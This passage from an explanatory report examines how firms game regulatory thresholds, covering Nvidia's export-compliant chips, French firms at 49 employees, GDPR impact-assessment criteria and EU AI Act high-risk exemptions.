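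A deal of any size can also avoid notification if it falls outside the definition of an acquisition. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion, about 150 times the threshold, for a licence to the technology of a smaller chip company, Groq, and hired its founder and core engineers. The parties apparently filed no notification. The FTC's notification office does not count a nonexclusive licence as an asset, and hiring people is not an acquisition. Two senators asked Nvidia in March 2026 whether it had chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, but nobody has established Nvidia's purpose. HSF Kramer argues that the rule should not apply, because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. Regulators could cover such deals by changing the definition, as they did in 2013 for certain pharmaceutical licences.

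### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known dispute over whether firms really stay below a threshold or only report that they do concerns France. Many French labour laws, including those requiring firms to set up a works council and share profits, have applied to firms with 50 or more employees. More than twice as many firms reported 49 employees as reported 50.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated the cost of this in their 2016 study *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In their model, better managers run larger firms, so without the laws the number of firms would decline smoothly with size. They used the spike at 49 and the shortage of firms above it to estimate how much the laws cost an employer, and found the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent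 of GDP, because in the model productive firms stay too small and wages do not fall enough to compensate. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 0.9 percent.

Those losses are real only if the firms were as small as they reported, and the headcounts came from tax returns that the firms filled in themselves. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, writing in the French journal *Économie et Statistique* in 2010, found a much weaker effect in payroll declarations, which list individual workers. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later concluded that many firms near the threshold under-report their staff. A firm that employs 53 people and reports 49 avoids the duties without shrinking, so the spike overstates the damage to productivity. Under-reporting undermines the law's purpose more than actually staying small would, because the firm's 53 workers lose protections that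 the law gives them.

### Chips designed to fit the export limits

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The rule included the data rate because training a large model means linking many chips together. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 GB/s.

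Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, lowering either number was enough to avoid the restriction. Within about a month, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 and an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s. Nvidia openly said that the chip met the government's test and that users could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. It later modified the newer H100 in much the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

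A year after the first rule, the bureau decided that some chips outside it were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped exempting chips with slow interconnects and replaced the old limits with two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) defines the processing score more precisely, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier, with lighter treatment, covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

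The bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 6. Dividing it into three equal chips gives each a TPP of 1,600 but leaves the density at 6, so each needs a licence. Dividing it into four gives each a TPP of 1,200, which is below every limit. Buyers can therefore still avoid the licence requirement by using smaller chips, but they have to connect four times as many.

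Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the second tier's limit of 2,400. Its chip has roughly the same area as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which brings the density down to 2.9, below the other limit of 3.2. The 2023 rule also exempted chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as the TPP stayed below 4,800. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, was above that, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with about 11 percent fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

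Nvidia's published specifications show what each design gave up:

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it can move data in and out of memory faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is producing answers, and the 2023 limits did not cover it. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reports that the administration reversed the decision three months later.

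### The position in late 2026

In January 2026 the government went much further and changed the threshold itself, as it had for mergers in 2001. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to send China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The limits fit existing products, since the rule names the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

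In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more Chinese buyers had licences but hardly any had received chips. China was also controlling imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

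By then, renting chips abroad was a more important way around the limits than redesigning them. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security had known for years that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries and overseas data centres, and cited reports of it in 2023. One defence is an aggregation rule based on ownership. In May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Such rules do not cover a Chinese customer who rents from an unrelated foreign firm.

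On 16 November 2026 the bureau announced a rule on sales to data centres abroad. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need licences, because the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get licences. It is too early to know how well the rule works.

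### Whether a compliant chip counts as gaming

Nvidia openly designed the A800 and H20 to fit the limits. This was clearly threshold-hugging, but it is less clear whether it defeated the purpose of the rules. A numerical export limit defines what companies may sell, and the US government did not want to end all chip sales to China. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips there, except the most powerful ones. Earlier that month she had warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

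The two remarks are easier to reconcile if we judge each chip by the danger that remains rather than the designer's motive. By that standard, the A800 was the worse failure. It gave up a third of the interconnect speed, kept all the processing power, and still worked well for training. The H20 gave up most of the processing power that the 2023 rule was meant to restrict. It was still good at running trained models, which the measures officials had chosen didn't capture. To avoid that gap, Nvidia would have had to build a worse chip than the law required.

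Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the export limit and was hurt when the government changed its mind about the chip. The risk of such a reversal probably discourages some designs of this kind, but unexpected rule changes are also hard on companies that are trying to comply. Under case-by-case licensing, applicants and politicians can pressure the officials who decide. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

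The January 2026 rule instead sets conditions that make a special Chinese version pointless. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers. A chip made only for China would therefore have an allowance of zero.

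## The GDPR's nine-criteria test for data protection impact assessments

Merger and chip export rules set exact numerical thresholds, so a company can calculate how far below them it is. The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law since May 2018, has a looser trigger. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation uses personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation, which the law calls the controller, decides whether its own plans meet that test.

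A DPIA must describe the processing (any use of personal data, from collection to deletion), show that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the controller must consult the regulator. A controller that wrongly skips the DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

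### How "high risk" became a count of two

Article 35 names three kinds of processing that need a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale use of especially sensitive data, such as health data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public

These are only examples of high-risk processing. Each national regulator must publish a list of other operations that need a DPIA, and may publish a list of operations that don't.

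The nine criteria come from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), usually known as WP248. The working party was an advisory group of European data protection regulators. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in 2018.

| Criterion | Explanation or example in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation or scoring | A company builds marketing profiles from people's use of its website |
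| 2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Processing that may exclude people or discriminate against them |
| 3. Systematic monitoring | Observing people in a public place or over a network |
| 4. Sensitive or highly personal data | Medical records, location data, diaries |
| 5. Large scale | Depends on the number of people, the volume of data, the duration and the area |
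| 6. Matching or combining datasets | Combining data in ways people would not reasonably expect |
| 7. Vulnerable people | Children, employees, patients, asylum seekers |
| 8. Innovative technology | Combining fingerprint and face recognition to control access to a building |
| 9. Keeping people from a right, service or contract | A bank checks a credit database before offering a loan |

Under the guidelines, a controller can in most cases assume that processing which meets two criteria needs a DPIA. One criterion can be enough, though, and some processing that meets two doesn't need a DPIA. For example, the guidelines consider a DPIA probably unnecessary for a doctor working alone, even though the doctor's processing meets two criteria by involving sensitive data and vulnerable patients. If processing meets two criteria but the controller still considers the risk low, it should record its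 reasons and the view of its data protection officer, who advises it on compliance. In unclear cases, the working party recommends doing the DPIA.

Planned safeguards do not lower the number of criteria met. A hospital that encrypts its records still has sensitive data about vulnerable people on a large scale. Changing the processing itself can lower the number, for example if a company stops making decisions automatically. WP248 is as strict about promised safeguards as the EU's Court of Justice was for protected wildlife sites.

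### A recruitment tool that meets four criteria or one

A hypothetical retail group has 20 regional companies that together receive 60,000 job applications a year. It buys software that uses a language model to read each CV and predict, as a score out of 100, how well the applicant would do the job. Recruiters see the scores but read every application and make every decision. The software uses no especially sensitive data and does not combine datasets.

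| Criterion | Fair reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Met: the software predicts performance at work | Met |
| Large scale | Met: 60,000 people across a country | Not met: a tiny share of the country's workforce |
| Innovative technology | Met: a language model judges people | Not met: employers have filtered CVs with software for years |
| Vulnerable people | Met: applicants have much less power than the employer | Not met: applicants are adults who chose to apply |
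| **Count** | **4** | **1** |

The argument about scale is the easiest to defend. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold, and the guidelines let a controller consider the people affected as a number or as a proportion of the relevant population. "Innovative" has no fixed meaning either, and any technology becomes less innovative as it spreads. The argument about vulnerability is weak, because the guidelines name employees as an example and extend the category to any case with an imbalance of power between the person and the controller. The group needs all three arguments to succeed, because if any one fails, the count returns to two.

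Counting only one criterion also lets the group say that it had little to explain, although it must still have considered whether a high risk was likely. If it accepted all four and argued that the risk was low anyway, it would have to document its reasons.

If the software rejected the bottom half of applicants without a recruiter's involvement, it would also meet the criteria on automated decisions and on access to a contract. The count would then be six on the fair reading and three on the narrow one. An employer that wants to avoid a DPIA therefore has a reason to keep a recruiter nominally in charge. The CJEU made this tactic less useful in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it.

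Splitting the processing can have the same effect as a narrow reading. If each regional company handles its own 3,000 applicants, the processing is harder to call large-scale. Each company might also treat the software as two separate operations: the language model turning a CV into a list of skills, and a simple formula turning that list into a score.

| Operation | Criterion met | Count if applicants are not vulnerable | Count if they are |
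|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting skills | Innovative technology | 1 | 2 |
| Calculating the score | Scoring | 1 | 2 |

The split avoids a DPIA only if applicants don't count as vulnerable, because then neither operation meets two criteria. If they do count, both operations meet two. A criterion about the people in the data applies to every part after a split, but criteria about size or technology may not.

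Article 35 has no strict aggregation rule. It allows one DPIA to cover a set of similar operations, such as the cameras in all of a railway company's stations, but this is meant to save work. A regulator could still reject the retail group's division, because the GDPR defines processing as an operation or a set of operations, and both steps here serve the single purpose of choosing staff.

### How the Board narrowed the national lists in 2018

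In 2018, 22 national authorities sent the EDPB their draft lists of processing that needs a DPIA, and the Board issued an opinion on each. Many of the drafts treated a single risk factor as enough. The Board asked those authorities to require at least one other criterion as well. It also asked authorities that had left out biometric, genetic or location data to add it, again in combination with another criterion. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, went through the opinions country by country, and its review gives these totals:

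| Risk factor | Drafts that treated it as enough alone | Drafts the Board asked to add it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric data used to identify people | 7 | 4 |
| Genetic data | 9 | 4 |
| Location data | 5 | 7 |
| Innovative technology | 7 | – |

Under the draft British or Italian list, the retail group's language model might have been enough by itself to require a DPIA. After the Board's opinions, the model also had to meet a second criterion, so the group had more to gain from reading the other criteria narrowly. The regulators narrowed the trigger themselves, in public, to make the rules more consistent across Europe, so this was not a case of gaming.

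The Board also told the Czech, Estonian and Greek authorities to delete their figures for "large scale" and use the guidelines' factors. Companies therefore have no number to stay just below, but regulators also have none to cite when a company claims that processing data on 60,000 people is not large scale.

The Board made a narrow reading harder by having a condition removed from the Czech draft, which had covered innovative technology only when someone used it for the first time in the country. W. Kuan Hon reports in SCL's *When to Conduct DPIAs?* (2018) that the Board wanted this change because it did not think high risk necessarily depends on being first. A company therefore can't rely solely on a competitor having used the technology earlier. But Hon also pointed out that the opinions gave companies arguments against regulators. For instance, the Board had said that sending data abroad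 or sharing control of it with another organisation should not count towards a DPIA at all.

### Missing, late and inadequate assessments

Regulators have punished several organisations for failures under Article 35. Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor in 2019 after a school tested facial recognition for taking attendance in a three-week trial with 22 pupils. The school had written a risk assessment, but the authority found it inadequate. A trigger based on size alone would have missed the trial, but the trial met at least three of the WP248 criteria because it involved biometric data, children and new technology.

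In 2020 the Finnish authority fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles without a DPIA. In 2023 the Dutch authority fined International Card Services, a credit card company, €150,000 for starting to check customers' identities online without one. The Italian authority fined the food delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each in 2021, but missing DPIAs were only one of many breaches. The British government admitted in July 2020 that it had launched its COVID-19 Test and Trace programme in May without completing a DPIA.

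A regulator can fine a controller for a missing DPIA without establishing a motive, so these decisions can't show how many controllers counted the criteria narrowly on purpose. Most of the circumstances suggest neglect, haste or misunderstanding. The British government was rushing out a programme in an emergency, and the Swedish school did attempt an assessment. An employer that tracks its staff plainly meets the criteria on monitoring and vulnerable people, so one carefully trying to stay below two criteria would probably have acted differently.

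The size of the fines may also explain why there is so little visible gaming. Suppose a DPIA costs €20,000, a controller that skips it has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, and the fine is €150,000. The expected fine is then €7,500, so a controller that cares only about money would skip the DPIA and have no need to pay a lawyer to argue that its processing meets too few criteria to require one.

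It is much harder to find out how often organisations wrongly screen themselves out of a DPIA. Analysts found so many solar farms at 49.9 MW because a planning register lists their capacity, but a controller that decides it meets only one criterion doesn't have to notify anyone. Even a completed DPIA can stay private unless the regulator asks for it or the controller has to consult the regulator. A regulator could learn more by asking a random sample of organisations for their screening decisions and recounting the criteria each one meets.

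### The complaint about too much paperwork

Some critics worry instead that the trigger is so low that it produces unnecessary DPIAs. An ordinary payroll system already meets two criteria, because WP248 treats employees as vulnerable people and sick leave records are health data. Taken literally, the rule of thumb would require a DPIA from almost every employer in Europe, for a kind of processing that regulators already understand well. Hon, writing for SCL, welcomed the Board's 2018 opinions partly because Article 35 otherwise seemed "somewhat technophobic".

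Needless DPIAs waste money and may also make the useful ones worse. Staff who fill in the same form for payroll, a newsletter and a door camera learn which answers get approval, and may give the same answers for a dangerous system. The accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar point in *The Audit Society* (1997), describing many audits as rituals that provide more comfort than information.

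National exemption lists are one remedy. The French authority has exempted routine personnel management in organisations with fewer than 250 employees, unless they use profiling. This brings back a numerical threshold, but few employers would stay below 250 employees just to avoid one DPIA. The exception for profiling is easier to game, because an employer can call its scoring tool an administrative aid. To prevent this, WP248 limits an exemption to processing that falls strictly within its terms.

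### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government avoids the yes-or-no decision for many of its own systems. Under a Treasury Board directive that took effect in 2019, a department that wants to automate administrative decisions, in whole or in part, must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers earn points for risk, for example if the decisions are hard to reverse or affect people's freedom or income. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system into one of four levels:

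| Score | Level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system |
| 26–50% | II | The system |
| 51–75% | III | A person |
| 76–100% | IV | A person |

Duties such as outside review and explanations to the public also become stricter at higher levels. The incentive to avoid any single line is therefore smaller than under Article 35, where the whole duty depends on one judgement. Yet each boundary is still a notch, and the one between Levels II and III matters a great deal to a department that wants full automation.

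Canada also treats safeguards differently from WP248. Further questions cover measures such as consultation and data quality checks. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available points for these, the tool deducts 15 percent from its risk score. A system with a raw score of 55 percent then falls from Level III to Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. This gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards. But each department answers the questions about its own system, so it can also reduce its duties by describing its safeguards generously.

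Departments must publish their results so outsiders can check them, but few assessments have been published so far. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University released a register of about 300 automated tools in the Canadian federal government, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Much of this gap has innocent explanations. Many of the tools do not help make decisions about people, the directive originally exempted systems that departments had built or bought before April 2020, and until 2023 it covered only services to the public, not internal ones such as staffing. Some departments may also not have complied. With so few published scores, a search for bunching just below 51 percent would reveal little.

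### The 2026 template

The EDPB has recently tried to make DPIAs more uniform. Its draft *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) lists the three cases in Article 35 and the nine criteria as tick-box reasons to conduct the DPIA. The Board announced the template in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) on 14 April, with a document explaining how to fill it in. Controllers don't have to use the template. But according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation* (2026), national authorities should align their own templates with it once the Board has considered responses to a consultation that closed on 9 June.

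The template has a field where the controller states what it has left out of the assessment and why. If one of the retail group's companies did a DPIA on its scoring formula alone, it would have to explain there why it had excluded the language model. The template also separates risks that exist when a system works as intended from those caused by accidents or attacks. This makes it harder for the company to write only about data security and ignore the risk of unfair scores.

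None of this affects a controller that never starts a DPIA. The template has a section for reasons to do a DPIA but none for reasons not to. It also doesn't state how many criteria must be ticked, so the rule of two remains in the 2017 guidelines. Requiring every controller to keep a one-page screening form, even when it decides against a DPIA, would do more to expose narrow counting of the criteria, but it would also add paperwork.

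### EU-wide lists and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend the GDPR and several other digital laws, would replace the national approach with a common one. The EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, along with a template and a method. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the same lists would apply to the EU's own institutions.

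A company operating in ten countries would then have one pair of lists to consult instead of ten. Longer and more specific lists would also leave less room to argue about words such as "innovative". If the list of processing that requires an assessment named the scoring of job applicants, the retail group could no longer avoid an assessment by claiming to meet only one criterion. It might instead describe its software as a tool for sorting applications, which would shift the gaming from undercounting criteria to redefining the processing. Companies would have more reason to game the list of exempt processing, because a description that convincingly matched an entry there would exempt them from the assessment.

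In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of the opinion, calls the common lists and templates "positive". According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the two regulators were less happy that the Commission would be able to modify them. The Commission could then remove a whole class of processing from Article 35 by editing the lists, so companies would have good reason to lobby it over the wording.

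Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026) reports that both regulators did support a higher threshold and a longer deadline for reporting data breaches. At present a controller must report a breach to its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The proposal would require a report only when the risk is high, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The regulators regretted that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment of the omnibus.

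They objected mainly to the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have narrowed the DPIA trigger without amending Article 35. Under the proposed definition, some information would fall outside the GDPR even though someone could use it to identify a person. Data outside the definition can't meet any of the nine criteria. For example, the retail group might replace applicants' names with codes before sending their CVs to a software supplier, and the supplier might then argue that it held no personal data and needed no DPIA. Ireland's sheep farmers escaped environmental assessment in much the same way, because grazing did not count as a "project".

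The governments of the member states rejected that change and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) says they agreed in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks between the EU institutions can begin once Parliament has a position too. Parliament may take a while to agree one. *Ranking*, by the campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy. By early December Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split in its largest political group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, controllers have to work with the national lists and the 2017 guidelines.

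## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses and its exemptions

The retail group in the previous section had to judge for itself whether its CV-scoring software posed a high risk. Under the EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, the software's developer makes a similar judgement but starts from a list of purposes. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless its developer can claim one of four exemptions. The resulting duties don't apply until December 2027, so there is little evidence of actual gaming. For now, the main evidence is the wording of the rules, which leaves developers several ways to game them.

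### What a listed use requires

The Act calls a system's developer the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify and reduce its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the system. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. Providers do the assessment themselves for most Annex III uses. Only some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, may need an outside body to do it.

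Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The retail group would not need this assessment for its hiring software, though it could still need a DPIA. Under amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer that needs both can copy parts of its DPIA into the fundamental rights impact assessment.

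The list in Annex III is exhaustive. The Commission can add uses under certain conditions, but until it does, these duties do not apply to a system with an unlisted purpose, however much harm it could do. A separate rule covers AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

### Four exemptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it performs only a limited task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published on 19 May, give examples on both sides of each line:

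| Exemption | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade each pupil wants to enter | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging errors and contradictions in it | Replacing it with a substantially different answer |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in completed benefit decisions | Proposing a new decision based on the old ones |
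| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant laws and internal guidance | Recommending how to decide the case |

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The law firm Freshfields describes this as letting providers "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk.

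A system is exempt if it meets any one of the four conditions. The Commission reads the Act as having no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, so a provider whose product meets a condition does not have to show that it is safe. The Commission also says that authorities should read the exemptions narrowly and that an exempt system should not materially influence a decision.

None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule applies even if the people profiled are not the ones the decision is about, so a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions could be exempt, but not if it evaluates the recruiters who made them.

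The profiling rule probably stops more gaming than the narrow reading of the exemptions, because almost any useful judgement about an applicant in hiring or credit is profiling. The rule is weaker where a provider can claim that its system assesses paperwork rather than people. For example, a tool that checks visa files for missing documents could qualify for an exemption. It would not qualify if it also estimated whether each applicant was telling the truth, but its provider might describe that estimate as a measure of the file's completeness.

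### A CV-screening product in and out of scope

The provider of the retail group's software could call the scoring a preparatory task, because recruiters read every application afterwards and make the decision. It could also call the scoring a narrow procedural task, because the software puts applications in order. Both descriptions are partly true, and the provider could use either without changing the product.

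Both claims would fail under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission does not treat a system as preparatory if it evaluates the specific case, or its task as narrow and procedural if it scores or ranks applications. The score is also a prediction about a person's work, so the profiling rule excludes every exemption anyway.

The provider would do better to change the product as well as the label:

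| What the software does | Classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Predicts each applicant's performance | High-risk |
| Sorts applicants into "high fit" and "low fit" | High-risk |
| Writes a skills profile that affects who reaches the shortlist | High-risk |
| Organises the contents of CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Arranges interview times | Exempt |

A provider that removes the score and sells only the database has not gamed the rule, since the software no longer evaluates candidates. But the boundary between an exempt database and a high-risk tool is hard to find. The Commission exempts a searchable database of CVs, yet it classifies as high-risk a tool that searches an agency's own CV database by criteria such as experience and skills and produces a shortlist. If a recruiter searches 3,000 CVs for people with five years of shop experience and fluent German,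 and the software returns 40, it could fit either description.

One possible distinction is that a plain search returns exact matches, while a language model might also find similar candidates and put the best ones first. A provider would then have a reason to describe its ranking as ordinary search. The Commission's draft is not entirely clear about the database example either, because it describes organising CVs as a narrow procedural task but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks.

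Classification can also depend on who uses the software. A program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside Annex III if only the jobseeker sees the results, but a similar program is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers. The classifications differ because the agency has power over who hears about which job. A provider could still sell much the same software to both.

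### Adding a recruiter or dividing the software

Under the GDPR's nine criteria, an employer could reduce the number of criteria it meets by keeping a recruiter nominally in charge. Under the draft guidelines, that tactic doesn't work for Annex III, because human involvement doesn't change whether a system's purpose is on the list. It can help show that the system's own task is preparatory, but a provider can't qualify for an exemption merely by requiring a person to approve the results. In one of the Commission's examples, software runs background checks and marks some applicants "high risk". A caseworker formally reviews each file, but in a busy office may never open the flagged ones.

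Splitting the software into parts doesn't avoid the high-risk rules either, at least when one provider sells all the parts. Under the draft, components whose joint output materially influences a decision count as one system, even if a component would be exempt on its own, so the retail group's skills extractor and scoring formula would count together. The same applies to AI agents that work together. This aggregation rule resembles the one courts developed for railways and pipelines, but it depends on what the parts do together and doesn't require a physical connection or overlapping dates.

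Parts that are "genuinely separable" can still be exempt, provided their output does not materially influence the decision. This leaves a loophole if different companies supply the parts. One company might sell the skills extractor as a document tool, and another might sell the formula. The formula might not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a simple weighted sum written by a person arguably doesn't. Each seller could then say that it had not sold a system for evaluating applicants.

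The employer that connects the parts may become responsible instead. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A provider therefore has a self-interested reason, as well as a legitimate one, to write such a restriction. The employer could then have to document a language model without help from the company that built it.

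### How the seller describes the purpose

The trigger depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. In the draft's general part, the European Commission explains that a provider can't avoid classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote them. For example, a company whose advertisement shows its assistant ranking job applicants has presented that as an intended use, even if its terms exclude it.

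The Commission also applies this to software with many uses. If a provider sells an assistant for almost any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose will include them, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Without this strict rule, "general office assistant" would be the obvious label for a hiring tool, because it is accurate and doesn't tie the seller to any particular use.

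Consistent exclusions may still work, and they take little effort. The provider can remove hiring from its advertisements, instructions and contracts while leaving the assistant just as good at ranking CVs. If customers use it for that anyway, the Act treats this as misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. The Act defines purpose mainly by what the provider writes, which may differ from how customers use the assistant. An authority that suspected a sham exclusion would probably want to see usage records or messages between sales staff and customers.

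Some entries also depend on the legal status of the person affected. The credit-scoring entry covers people but not companies. In the Commission's view, it does not cover a lender that checks a company owner's personal credit to back a loan to the company, because the company is the main beneficiary. A lender could therefore avoid the Act by favoring customers who borrow through companies, although the cost of setting up a company makes this a clumsy method.

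The draft is not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means. It also came after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Until then, a provider that departs from the draft should at least carefully record its reasons, because national authorities are likely to start from the Commission's reading.

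### The dispute over the register

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a law to amend the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It would have ended the duty to register systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3), though providers would still have had to keep their reasons on file. The Commission argued that the paperwork of registration was disproportionate because these systems are not legally high-risk.

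The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, warning that removing registration would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to. An authority can ask for a provider's file only if it knows that the provider exists and has claimed an exemption. With a register, it can search for every hiring tool whose provider claims an exemption and start with the least plausible claims.

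The lawmakers kept registration. Parliament backed the amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but deletes two items from the form: the list of countries where the provider sells the system and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk.

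Deleting the summary saves little work, because the provider must still write the full reasons for its own file. It also removes the most useful item for anyone looking for redefinition. The entry will still state the system's purpose and the exemption claimed, but not why the provider thinks that, say, a CV tool performs a preparatory task. Authorities can request the full reasons, but Article 6 gives journalists, competitors and rejected applicants no such right.

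Even under the original rules, a provider had to register only if it accepted that its system had a listed use and then claimed an exemption. A provider that argued the use was not on the list registered nothing. For example, the Commission places software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording outside Annex III. A provider whose product might be covered may therefore prefer to argue that Annex III doesn't apply, which leaves no public record, rather than claim an exemption.

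### Later dates and older systems

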